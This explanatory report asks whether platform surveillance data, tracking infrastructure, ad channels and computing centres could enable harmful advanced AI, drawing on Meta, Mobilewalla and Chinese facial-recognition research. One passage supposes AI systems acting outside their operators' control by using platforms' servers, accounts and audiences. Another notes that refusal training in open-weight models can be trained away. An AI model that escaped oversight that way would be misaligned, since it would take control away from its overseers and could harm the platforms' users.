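# Could data and infrastructure built for platform surveillance enable harmful advanced AI?

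## What have platform companies built to track their users, and what harms are feared from it?

Platform surveillance is the routine recording of what people do, where they are and whom they know, by companies that earn money from predicting or influencing behaviour. Google and Meta, the best-known examples, offer most of their services free and charge advertisers to reach people who are likely to respond. To serve those advertisers, the companies have built large stores of personal data, systems that gather it, data centres that process it, and apps and websites that reach billions of people.

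Critics have long objected to platform surveillance on privacy grounds. A newer worry is that somebody could use its data and infrastructure to build or run dangerous AI. That claim needs its own evidence, because a practice can wrong millions of people without adding to the danger from AI.

### The four assets

The companies mostly store behavioural data, meaning records of actions such as clicks, viewing time, searches, purchases and movements. Text or video that people publish is a different kind of material, though the same company often holds both. Behaviour is also recorded away from screens. In Salon's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*, privacy lawyer Anne Toomey McKenna describes a shopper's Saturday morning. The car logs speed, route and passengers, while the phone logs location and apps. The shop's cameras identify the customer's face, and a phone payment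 records the purchase.

Companies track users through tools embedded in apps and websites. App developers add software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made blocks of code, for purposes such as showing advertisements. Companies have used SDKs to collect location data that they can sell to people who want to follow somebody, according to *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, a special report by the Committee to Protect Journalists. Websites such as shops and newspapers usually use a pixel, an invisible image or snippet of code that they put on their own pages and that notifies the platform of each visit.

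Companies need a shared identifier to join records from thousands of apps and sites. On a phone, they can use the mobile advertising identifier, a code that the operating system assigns to the device and that the user can reset. The code doesn't contain a name, but some brokers sell a service that matches such codes with names and street addresses. On the web, companies that know the same browser by different codes can link those codes, a practice called cookie matching. Advertisers can also upload their own customer data to Google, which matches it with data from websites and apps. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2025) describes both cookie matching and these uploads. Two campaigning groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and ICCL Enforce, a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), filed the complaint against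 Google with the US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It is an advocates' document, though much of it relies on Google's own technical pages.

Deciding what to show each user takes a great deal of computation, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. In 2016 Facebook described an internal system that had trained more than a million models and made over six million predictions a second, figures that Shoshana Zuboff quotes in *Caveat Usor*. They are ten years old and show only how early this demand for compute arose. Platform companies now also train general-purpose AI, and Meta originally bought many of its chips to rank short videos and later used them for language models.

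The last asset is the set of channels through which platforms reach users: feeds, search pages, inboxes, notifications and app stores. Platforms own these channels and sell advertising slots in them. Anyone with a modest budget can buy a slot and choose who will see the ad.

### One auction, step by step

Most advertising on websites and apps goes through real-time bidding, an automated auction for an advertising slot in which data about the viewer goes out to many possible buyers. When somebody opens a free weather app with an empty slot, for example, an SDK in the app collects details from the phone and sends them in a message called a bid request to an ad exchange, the marketplace that runs the auction. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc* lists the contents of such messages: the advertising identifier, the time, the name of the app, the maker of the phone and, if the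 user shares location, the precise position.

EPIC and ICCL Enforce found in Google's documentation that its bid requests can also include the exact address of a web page, a latitude and longitude that Google coarsens by an undisclosed amount, and labels that outside data companies have attached to the person. The industry's standard list of audience labels has about two thousand entries, including one for payday and emergency loans. A parallel list for content has codes for bankruptcy, divorce and cancer. In its *2026 Authorized Buyers releases archive* (2026), Google told buyers that from 15 October 2026 it would also fill in the requests' standard category fields for sites and apps.

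The FTC's technology blog explains that the exchange sends the request to firms that bid on behalf of advertisers, potentially dozens at once. Several exchanges may each auction the same slot. Every bidder can look up the identifier in its files, decide what this viewer is worth to a client, and respond. Google allows less than a tenth of a second for the whole auction. The winner's advertisement appears under the forecast, but the losing bidders have received the same data.

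The limits on bidders keeping the data are mostly contractual. Google's rules forbid bidders to retain and reuse it, and let Google audit each buyer at most once a year. But the industry's standards body concedes that "there is no technical way to limit the way data is used" after a vendor receives it, in a passage that EPIC and ICCL Enforce cite. In an internal discussion that the complaint dates to 2014 or earlier, a senior Google executive asked whether bidders were reselling data, and colleagues answered that finding out was "tough because we mostly send data, not ingest."

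From there the data can reach data brokers, companies that buy, combine and sell personal data about people they have no direct dealings with. One broker, Mobilewalla, bid in auctions for its clients and, the FTC alleges, kept the contents of bid requests even when it lost. The company estimated that auctions supplied about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020. In that period it collected more than two billion distinct advertising identifiers, and for 2019 alone it had locations for over 273 million of them. It also bought records from other brokers, including phone numbers tied to identifiers, and stored everything indefinitely. Clients could license the raw data (identifier, latitude, longitude and time) or a ready-made audience, such as pregnant women. One client wanted to find nurses at certain health centres and recruit them for a competitor. The company also passed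 data on for government purposes.

These are a regulator's allegations, and they cover events only up to 2022. *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), which the FTC published in the Federal Register in December 2024, describes the settlement. The order applies only to Mobilewalla, which it bans from collecting or retaining auction data for anything except taking part in the auction. Arielle Garcia, who runs the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, told CPJ in June 2026 that the harvesting of bid requests was "alive and well". Google began offering a setting this year that it said would limit what its auctions share, but users have to switch it on. Joseph Cox, a reporter who has covered the trade for years, told CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning before anyone can use it.

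ICCL's *The Biggest Data Breach*, by Johnny Ryan, gives the best available estimate of the volume of broadcasts. In May 2022 it put the total at 294 billion a day about people in the United States and 197 billion a day about people in Europe, or roughly 178 trillion a year. That is 747 a day for the average American and 376 for the average European. Outsiders cannot check the counts because Ryan keeps his industry source confidential, and he considers them low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon. ICCL's *RTB online ad auctions*, which has entries up to May 2025, still gives the 2022 total. Index Exchange's *Exchange Efficiency* now advertises 500 billion requests a day, but that is a marketing claim about the requests one exchange processes, so it isn't comparable with ICCL's count. Many broadcasts must repeat the same identifier in the same place a few minutes later, so each one doesn't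 necessarily add a new fact about a person. The repetition still helps with tracking, because frequent location records can be joined to show the person's route.

The number of companies receiving the data is also less certain than campaign material suggests. ICCL counted 4,698 companies that Google allowed to receive data about Americans in 2022. EPIC and ICCL Enforce, using the same public Google list, counted 2,365 in January 2025, and some of those measure advertisements rather than bid to place them.

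### Zuboff's account

Zuboff calls the platforms' business model "surveillance capitalism". By her account, Google found during the dot-com bust that its logs of user activity held more data than it needed to improve its search engine, an excess she calls "behavioural surplus". The company used this surplus to predict which advertisements people would click, sold the benefit of those predictions to advertisers, and reported in 2004 that revenue had risen by 3,590% over about four years. Other firms copied the method, and competition pushed them all to improve their predictions. They did this first by collecting more data, then by collecting more kinds of data (from homes, cars and bodies), and finally by shaping behaviour, which she argues is the surest way to predict it. She calls the resulting capacity "instrumentarian power", which works through cues, rewards and comparisons, without threats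 of violence. She insists that the technology is separable from the business model, and that a digital world without surveillance capitalism is easy to imagine. Her account explains well why companies collect so much data, but it is weaker evidence of how far they succeed in changing behaviour, since companies with an incentive to do so may still do it badly.

### Three kinds of model

Arguments about platforms and AI often conflate recommender models with foundation models, though the two have little in common. A recommender model uses behavioural data to produce scores that predict which item or advertisement a given user will respond to. A foundation model is trained on broad data, such as text, images and code, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are foundation models. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest general capability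 of its time, and fears about weapons and hacking are mainly about frontier models. A recommender can be very large and still be unable to write a sentence. Evidence that click data improves a recommender is therefore not evidence that it makes a frontier model more dangerous.

### The feared harms

The feared harm most directly linked to tracking is that AI will identify and target people at scale. This relies on deanonymisation, the linking of a record or account that carries no name to a real person. A US executive order of February 2024, quoted by EPIC and ICCL Enforce, warned that hostile states could use AI to find patterns across unrelated datasets and so expose people whose links to government do not show in any single dataset. Domestic agencies also buy personal data. McKenna reports that the FBI's director confirmed to Congress in March 2026 that the bureau purchases location histories.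 Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that personal data in commercial foundation models can be used for military targeting.

Advanced AI could strengthen the mass manipulation that Zuboff fears. A system that knows a person's habits and can write or talk might persuade that person more effectively than an advertisement could, and a platform could use it on all its users at once.

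Help with weapons or cyberattacks has a much looser connection to advertising, since learning chemistry, for example, doesn't require shopping records. If platforms contribute to these harms, it is more likely through their computing centres, which could train a capable model, or their advertising channels, which could deliver an attack. Omer Benjakob of the newspaper Haaretz described to CPJ how spyware sellers propose to infect a device through an advertisement. The attacker would work out the target's advertising identifier, buy a slot that only that device will see, and deliver the infection when the advertisement loads. Benjakob and a fellow investigator said no confirmed infection of this type had become public.

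The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian is more concerned with entrenched political power. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, he describes a "surveillance ratchet" in which prediction creates demand for data, the data can be resold, and buyers use it for more prediction, until those in office find the result too useful to ignore. His opening example is a State Department programme, reported in March 2025, to use AI to review the social media of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The case is troubling, but reviewing posts that people chose to publish does not require advertising identifiers.

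Finally, AI systems might act outside their operators' control. A platform's assets would then matter mainly because such a system could run on the platform's servers, work through its accounts, and reach its audience.

### Marginal contribution

The State Department case is a reminder that a harm can involve a platform without depending on what the platform built. The quantity of interest is the marginal contribution of an asset, meaning what it adds to a dangerous capability beyond what the same actor could achieve without it. Estimating it comes down to these questions:

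- Does the capability need the asset at all?
- Could the actor get the asset, or a good enough substitute, some other way?
- Can the asset be transferred, by sale, theft or copying?
- At which step could a safeguard act?

Mobilewalla's ability to work out where people live is a small example of a capability built on tracking data. It needs long location histories, and the chief executive credited the company's accuracy to its cheap storage of older data. Some 40% of the company's data came from other brokers, so closing the ad auctions alone would have reduced the capability without eliminating it. The capability was also easy to transfer, because the company licensed its raw data. There are few places to intervene. Users can keep their precise location out of a bid request by turning off location sharing, and an exchange could remove it before broadcasting the request. After that, only contracts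 and the law can limit the data's use, and the FTC's settlement came almost seven years after the earliest collection in its complaint.

A computing centre is nearly the opposite. Nobody can copy it, few actors could build a substitute, and its owner can cut off a customer in the middle of a job. A channel to users falls somewhere between the two, since an outsider can rent access to it for an afternoon but cannot take it.

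## Does data collected from users make frontier models more capable of harm?

Platform users publish posts, pictures and videos, and they leave behavioural data as they scroll, click and buy. Many now also have long conversations with chatbots that the chatbot companies can store. Companies can train frontier models directly on posts and conversations. Click histories mostly go into recommender models, which offer little help with weapons or hacking. Recordings of people can still make AI more capable when they show what the model has to learn, as with Chinese police video and Meta's recordings of its own staff.

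### Posts and conversations

Meta says its general AI learns from publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram and people's interactions with its AI features. It offers these as examples, so the list may not be complete. The only posts it names are those that users chose to share publicly, but using an AI feature is enough for a person's conversations with it to be included.

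It is hard to know how much the posts add. Their slang, captions and everyday talk in many languages probably help a chatbot sound natural and understand pictures. But few posts explain laboratory methods, and a developer without a social network can get plenty of similar writing from the open web. The posts therefore probably add little to the capabilities that people fear most.

Conversations are more interesting to a developer because they show what people want from a model and where it fails. When a user reports that the model's program crashed on line 40, the developer gets a correction it might otherwise have paid for. (Training on users' approval is a separate issue, where the main danger is manipulation.) A user might also paste an unpublished protocol or private code into a chat, which could give the company technical knowledge that isn't on the web. But in most technical conversations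 the user is learning from the model, so a developer who wanted a model to know more biology would do better to train it on biology papers.

### How a recommender learns from actions

An advertising recommender has to rank thousands of ads within milliseconds, and Meta's systems process millions of candidates a second, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026). Older systems relied heavily on features that engineers designed by hand, such as a count of the sports ads a person clicked last month. Some used one model for the history of events and another for everything else, and lost information when passing results between them.

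Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta proposed another approach in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), which later research on scaling recommenders cites, including *Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View* (2025). Their design, the Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit (HSTU), treats a person's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. The sequence alternates between what the person saw and what the person did: item 1, action 1, item 2, action 2, and so on. To rank a new item, the model estimates

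p(next action | all earlier items and actions, the item now on offer)

Engineers call this a generative recommender because it learns to continue a sequence, though it continues it with actions and items instead of sentences.

Suppose a user watched a running video to the end, skipped a recipe and clicked on an advertisement for shoes, and the model estimates a 3% chance that they will click on a second shoe advertisement. If they do click, the penalty for that estimate is −ln(0.03), or about 3.5. For an estimate of 10%, it would have been only 2.3. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that similar histories produce a higher estimate. Over billions of examples, the model learns which sorts of people respond to which sorts of items. Engineers often report the result as normalised entropy, where lower is better. This is the average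 penalty divided by the penalty for giving every user the same average click rate.

Meta's main model of this type for advertising is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Meta calls GEM a foundation model because its other advertising models build on it, but GEM is still a recommender. It is trained on the content of ads and on records of how people interact with ads and ordinary posts (Meta, 2025). Its input includes a history of clicks, views and other events, which can run to thousands of entries, and attributes such as the user's age and location and the ad's format. GEM's layers alternate between processing the history and combining it with these attributes, so the model does not have to compress the history into a short summary at the start.

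Meta then uses GEM to train hundreds of smaller, faster models that serve users directly, partly by training them to match GEM's predictions. Meta keeps training GEM on fresh data. The terms for collecting that data can be very loose. Meta tells visitors to its engineering blog, for instance, that by clicking or navigating the site they agree to let it collect information "on and off Facebook through cookies".

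*Training GEM at LLM Scale* (Meta, 2026) describes training GEM on several thousand of the newest graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. It reports that the model has trillions of "sparse" parameters and billions of "dense" ones. The sparse parameters sit mainly in embedding tables, which store a list of numbers for each feature of a user or an item, and the model looks up only the entries that an example needs. Most of GEM is therefore a reference table about Meta's own users and advertisements, which would be of little use to another company and even less use for answering questions about chemistry.

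One of the engineers' shortcuts also shows that a click history is very different from an argument or a computer program. The layers that relate events in a history to one another originally compared every event with every other, which takes L² comparisons for a history of length L. Meta found that it could cut the history into blocks of 64 events and compare events only within each block, which takes 64 × L comparisons. For a history of 6,400 events, this reduces the number of comparisons from about 41 million to about 410,000, and the predictions remained about as good. Other layers still relate the history to the advertisement, so GEM still uses the longer past. But a language model that could never connect one passage of 64 words with another would soon be unable to follow a proof.

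Meta reports that in the second quarter of 2025 GEM raised ad conversions, meaning purchases and other results that advertisers want, by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed. These percentages are modest for so much effort, though the gains must be worth a great deal of money. They show that behavioural data improves advertising, which is what Meta collected it for.

### Why predicting clicks does not teach biology or hacking

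Language models also learn by prediction, but predicting clicks should not produce equally broad abilities because the two tasks require a model to learn different things. A language model that predicts, word by word, a page explaining how to grow a virus in the laboratory improves by learning the procedure. To predict who will open that page, a recommender improves by learning that virologists open similar pages, which it could do even without access to the text. GEM does receive a representation of each ad's content, but training rewards it only for picking up the parts that affect people's responses.

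The same goes for hacking. A recommender may learn that people who read about firewalls are likely to buy one, but finding a flaw in a firewall takes knowledge of its code. This argument rests on how the models work rather than on test results, because there is no obvious way to test knowledge of biology in a model whose output is the probability of a click.

The boundary between recommendation models and general-purpose models could become less clear. In 2025 Meta planned for GEM, its ad recommendation model, to learn from text, images, audio and video across its apps, and eventually to use extra computation to reason before it answers. A model trained this way might acquire some general knowledge, but that knowledge would come from the text and video, which a language model can learn from without the click histories.

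Research on filtering training data supports this view of where dangerous knowledge comes from. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed specialist biology text from the data used for pretraining, the first and largest stage in which a language model learns from text. They wanted to protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can train the refusals away. If the model never learned the biology, an attacker has to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering builds safeguards that resist tampering.

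Their material was technical writing. An appendix contains instructions for rewriting "a dense scientific document" as a lecture, or as an exam on knowledge that is likely to be unique to that document. If removing such documents makes a model less dangerous, then a good part of the danger came from them. A platform's click logs contain nothing comparable. Its public posts may contain a little, but most specialist biology is in journals, textbooks and databases, not in data that advertising companies collected by watching their users.

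The result is about biology and may not extend to hacking. A filter for hacking would probably be harder to build, because ordinary programmers and defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering also does not stop a user from pasting the removed papers into a prompt. Both problems involve documents and code, so deleting advertising profiles would not help with either.

### Police video and Chinese face recognition

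The best evidence that surveillance data can be used to build AI comes from policing. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. Police departments and other public-security agencies give these companies access to street-camera video when they hire them to analyse it. One contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province, signed in August 2018, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company can train software on such data for the police, then use the same data or the trained algorithm in a product that helps shops track customers through their stores.

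The economists wanted to know whether access to the video led companies to produce more commercial software. They compared only companies that had won police contracts, because a contract also brings money, reputation and political contacts, which would have skewed a comparison with companies that had none. They called a contract "data-rich" if, when it was awarded, the agency's prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Among the firms whose first government contract came from a public-security agency, that contract was data-rich for 387 and data-scarce for 532.

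To build the dataset, the economists matched 7,837 facial-recognition firms with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Chinese firms must register new software with a ministry, and the economists used these registrations to count each firm's products. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest into commercial, government and general software.

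The method is a triple-differences design. It measures how a firm's output changed after its first contract, compares that change across firms, and tests whether it was larger when the contract was data-rich. The equation is

y_it = Σ_T β1_T · T_it · Data_i + Σ_T β2_T · T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

where y_it is the number of commercial products that firm i has released up to half-year t. T_it marks the number of half-years before or after the contract, and Data_i equals 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 otherwise. The term γ_i removes fixed differences between firms, α_t removes changes that affected the whole industry, and ε_it is the error. The β2 terms then follow firms with data-scarce contracts, while the β1 terms give the additional output of firms with data-rich ones. The economists estimated the same equation for government software.

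| Time since first contract | Commercial products added by data-scarce firms | Extra commercial products at data-rich firms | Extra government products at data-rich firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.22 | 0.97 (0.45) | 0.82 (0.52) |
| 2 years | 4.02 | 0.82 (0.49) | 1.15 (0.57) |
| 3 years | 5.81 | 1.86 (0.55) | 2.91 (0.64) |

After three years, firms with data-rich police contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than they would have with data-scarce ones, a difference equal to 20.2% of the level before the contract. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9%. The commercial estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. Firms with data-scarce contracts added 5.8 commercial products over the same period, so a data-rich contract raised that growth by about a third.

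The firms that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded, with average capital of $35.3 million against $19.9 million, and had already produced more software. These differences could explain their later output. But Beraja and colleagues found no significant difference in output trends before the contracts, and the estimate barely changed when they allowed firms of differing productivity to grow at different rates. The effect also held after they controlled for the contract's value, the tasks it specified and the wealth of the prefecture. To test whether political connections explained the result, they dropped contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts from each firm's home province, and still found the effect.

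Firms with data-rich contracts also went on to produce more software for storing and transmitting data, so they might simply have become better at handling large datasets. But adjusting for how much of this software a firm had made beforehand hardly changed the main estimate, which suggests that the video or the algorithms trained on it mattered directly.

That is strong evidence for a causal effect, but the outcome is a count of products, which does not directly measure their accuracy. The economists also did not observe what data each firm received, so they used the density of cameras as a stand-in. Their neural network was much better at recognising what a product did than who it was for, and its median accuracy on the intended customer was 72%.

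Whether the result generalises depends on how well the data match the task. Facial recognition requires many images of the same faces from different angles, which street cameras provide, and private companies had no good substitute. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with satellite images and health records, two other fields in which governments hold most of the data. A platform's nearest equivalent would be a large store of photographs labelled with names. Records of clicks and purchases don't match tasks in biology or hacking in this way, so the finding gives no reason to expect them to make a model better at either. It does show that surveillance data can increase the production of surveillance software, and the effect was larger for software made for governments.

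### Recording employees to train agents

Behavioural data can be used to train general AI when it shows how to carry out a task. In April 2026 Meta told employees in the United States that it was installing software on their computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and to take occasional snapshots of the screen. iTnews published Reuters' account of the internal memos in *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone confirmed the programme and said the company would use the data only to train models.

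Meta wanted the recordings to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to the memo, its models still struggled with simple operations such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut. Models can learn little about these operations from text, because people rarely write down where they moved the mouse. A recording can pair what was on the screen with what a competent person did next, and with enough of these pairs a model can learn to choose the action itself. Meta's software could record every step of filing an expense claim, whereas an advertising log might record only that somebody clicked on a pair of shoes.

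The company also hoped its agents would learn from corrections. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that agents would eventually do most of the work while people directed and reviewed it. He said the agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better the next time.

Meta suspended the programme, which it called the Model Capability Initiative, in June 2026. Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which draws largely on Business Insider. They feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some expected the resulting agents to replace them. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could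 open the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta switched the programme off within hours. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the suspension on 22 June. It was still in force on 15 September, according to Mathur (2026) in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. Meta says it has not cancelled the programme and would make it optional if it came back.

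Meta certainly tracked people to improve general AI, but it is unclear whether the recordings improved any model. A Meta manager said in July that the company had not used them to train its latest models, according to Business Insider. The same month, Bosworth reportedly told a staff meeting that the data had been more useful than Meta expected. Both statements could be true if researchers had tried the data only in experiments, but Meta has not explained how it used the data.

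If the method works, the improvement would carry over to harmful uses more readily than anything learned from advertising clicks. An agent that can operate ordinary software reliably could also do the tedious parts of a fraud or a break-in, such as filling in forms or moving through an unfamiliar control panel. It would still have to get knowledge of the target's weaknesses from another source. The method also doesn't depend on owning a platform. The recordings came from Meta's staff, not users of Facebook or Instagram, and any large employer could make similar ones or pay people to produce them. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* mentions a report from January that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. These files lack the individual mouse movements, but they show what finished office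 work looks like.

### Do advertising companies have the best models?

An advertising platform is not necessary for building a frontier model, and Meta's experience suggests that it is not sufficient either. Meta has had trouble keeping up despite its data about users, so such data is probably not the main ingredient. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, Bosworth said that the company uses models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for some of its own development work. Google also depends on advertising, but Anthropic and OpenAI became leading developers without a social network or an advertising exchange.

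Meta's choice of suppliers is a rough guide to model capability, since companies also rent models for their price and speed. Meta's position may also be improving. On the day Kantrowitz published the interview in July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which it said was competitive on leading benchmarks and cost less than rival models.

Bosworth said Meta's earlier Llama models had been near the front, but the company put all of its promising ideas into Llama 3 and had too little exploratory research left for Llama 4. It fell behind on reasoning and on "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of a model for each piece of text. It responded by securing more computing power and hiring researchers. When Kantrowitz listed the ingredients of a good model, Bosworth added "great data", but he did not blame a shortage of data for Meta falling behind, and the company had billions of users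 throughout.

He described the value of Meta's data in terms of products, telling Kantrowitz that the company has a better chance than almost anyone else of understanding who a user is and what that user is trying to do. He has an obvious interest in presenting the data as a strength while Meta's models are behind. But the advantage he described is in personalizing an assistant, which is different from improving a model's scientific knowledge. The same data could also make an assistant better at influencing its user.

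Google's success is harder to interpret. It has advertising data, but it also has a long history of AI research, large computing centres, and a search engine that copies much of the public web. That copy contains the sort of text that language models learn from, and Google can make it without tracking anybody. Comparing developers does not show how much each of these advantages contributed, so Google's success is not evidence that click histories are valuable.

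The contrast between advertising companies and other AI developers is also fading, because chatbot companies now hold large user records. A long conversation may reveal a person's health, job and worries more directly than a list of websites, and people often volunteer these details. These records could help OpenAI and Anthropic improve their models and keep their customers. But people came to the chatbots because the models were already good, so when a company has both a strong model and a large store of conversations, the model may be the reason it has the conversations.

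## Can computing centres built for feeds and advertising train frontier models?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that can work on a single job for weeks. Before it trained large language models, Meta had already bought thousands of such chips to recommend videos. Its engineers reported that the buildings were easier to reuse for language models than most of the machines inside.

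### From Reels to Llama

Facebook's feed originally ranked posts that a user's friends had interacted with, and most users have only a few hundred friends. Reels, Meta's answer to TikTok, recommends short videos from strangers, so a model has to choose from everything people upload. Meta's chief executive told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024) that the pool of candidates grew from thousands of items to hundreds of millions. Meta needed graphics processors (GPUs) to rank them.

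Meta didn't have enough GPUs to catch up with TikTok as fast as Mark Zuckerberg wanted. He says he decided never to be in that position again, so he ordered twice as many GPUs as Reels and the feed needed. He expected to use the spare ones to train some kind of large model, but guessed it would be another model for ranking content. This is his own recollection of a decision that turned out well, but it is more believable because he attributes the decision to a past mistake and doesn't claim to have foreseen chatbots.

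A cluster is a group of chips on a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. According to Meta's history of its infrastructure, its first AI clusters had about 4,000 GPUs each and were all used to train ranking and recommendation models. A typical job used only 128 GPUs, so a cluster could run about thirty jobs at once. When Meta turned to language models in 2022, its engineers had a few weeks to scale a job from 128 GPUs to 2,000 and then 4,000.

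The larger jobs were harder to run because the GPUs have to work in step. Each processes its share of the text, and then they combine their results to update the model before any can go on. One slow GPU holds up all the others, and one failure can stop the whole job, which then restarts from the last saved copy. If each GPU failed once in five years, a job on 128 GPUs would stop about every two weeks, one on 4,000 about every eleven hours, and one on 24,000 about every two hours. Meta's experience with websites was of limited help because a website can send a failed request to another server. The company says that it and its partners eventually cut the rate of interruptions about fiftyfold.

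In late 2023 Meta built two clusters, each with 24,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading GPU for AI. Each cluster used all the power available in one data-centre building. Meta used both to train Llama 3, its 2024 language model. Its researchers kept finding that more computing produced better models, so they asked for a cluster several times larger. Meta normally puts five or more identical buildings on one site. To build the larger cluster, it emptied five data centres that had been running its services and filled them with 129,000 H100s within months.

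### How long a frontier-scale run would take

A useful yardstick is a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that some laws use to decide which developers have extra duties. The time it takes is

days = 10^26 / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The results below assume a utilisation of 40%.

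| Hardware | Assumed peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 A100s, a typical ranking job | 312 | about 72,000 (200 years) |
| 4,000 A100s, an early cluster | 312 | about 2,300 |
| 24,000 H100s, a cluster of late 2023 | 1,000 | about 120 |
| 129,000 H100s, the five emptied data centres | 1,000 | about 22 |

The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, is an assumption, because Meta's history doesn't name the GPUs in its first clusters. With the older V100, the run would take about two and a half times as long. The peak speeds are rounded figures for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large clusters often run at less than 40% of peak speed, and at 30% the biggest cluster would need 30 days. The table leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments and any training after the main run.

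By this estimate, an early ranking cluster would have taken more than six years to train such a model, which is too long to be useful. The largest cluster is about a hundred times faster. Better chips account for a factor of about three and more chips for a factor of 32, which is why space and electricity mattered so much.

Llama 3 is a more modest test. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg said Meta trained a smaller version on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If Meta trained the largest version on the same amount of text, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That would take 44 days on one of the 24,000-chip clusters, but well over two years on an early cluster. Training runs have since grown, and one of 10^27 FLOP would occupy even the 129,000 H100s for more than seven months.

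### What Meta could reuse

Electricity was probably the most valuable thing Meta already had. Zuckerberg told Patel that permits for power plants and transmission lines take years, and he expected energy to limit AI companies before money did. At 700 watts each, 129,000 H100s draw about 90 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. He said a whole data centre in 2024 commonly used 50 to 100 megawatts. A rival with the same money but no buildings already supplied with power might have waited years for what Meta arranged in months.

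The buildings were not ideal, however. In 2023 the engineers had no time to change the cooling, so they adapted the H100 servers to use air cooling. They also moved supporting machines out of the halls to pack the GPUs closer together, according to another account by Meta. Nvidia's next generation of GPUs ran too hot for air cooling. Meta's older data centres have no built-in liquid cooling, so it installed the new GPUs in units of six racks, two for GPUs and four for cooling equipment.

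Old sites also contribute less as clusters grow. Meta is building Prometheus, a cluster that will draw a gigawatt, by combining several existing buildings with weatherproof tents and space in other companies' data centres nearby. Its next cluster, Hyperion, is meant to reach five gigawatts, far more than anything Meta built for its feeds.

Meta's engineers could reuse more of their networking knowledge than of their networking equipment. The ranking clusters used RoCE, which lets machines write directly into each other's memory over Ethernet, the ordinary network of data centres. Meta had four years' experience with RoCE, but no RoCE cluster larger than 4,000 GPUs. The engineers knew from ranking jobs that a few heavy streams of data can congest one path while others sit unused, and language models caused the same problem. Meta had to redesign how it spread the traffic, but it used RoCE in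 one of its two 24,000-GPU clusters and trained the largest Llama 3 model there.

Some of Meta's know-how came from research outside its recommendation systems. Its researchers already had clusters of up to 16,000 GPUs connected by InfiniBand, a network technology common in supercomputers. These clusters were separate from the systems that ran Meta's apps, although advertising paid for both.

The total number of GPUs a platform owns is a poor guide to what it can train. Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of 2024, but its two clusters for large models used about 48,000 in total. Many of the others were training recommenders or serving users. Using them to train a language model would have made the feed and the advertising worse, and the GPUs would still have needed a network that let them work together.

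### Chips made for recommendations

Meta also designs its own chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) series. It designed the early versions to run finished recommender models, a task called inference. By early 2026 it had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips to select posts and ads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*.

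These chips are cheap to run because they do less. In *Meta preparing to deploy four new homegrown chips to handle AI*, Meta vice-president Yee Jiun Song told Griffin and Ludlow that "we can cut out things that we don't need". Some of the missing features matter for training a language model. When a finished model writes an answer, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory for each new word but does little arithmetic with them, so fast memory matters most. In training, the chip works on many words at once and does far more arithmetic. It also has to store intermediate results and constantly exchange updates with thousands of other chips. New software alone therefore can't turn a data centre full of ad-scoring chips into a frontier training cluster.

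Chips that will never train a language model can still help indirectly, by freeing other chips for that work. Zuckerberg said that once MTIA took over running Meta's recommenders, the company could keep its expensive Nvidia GPUs for training.

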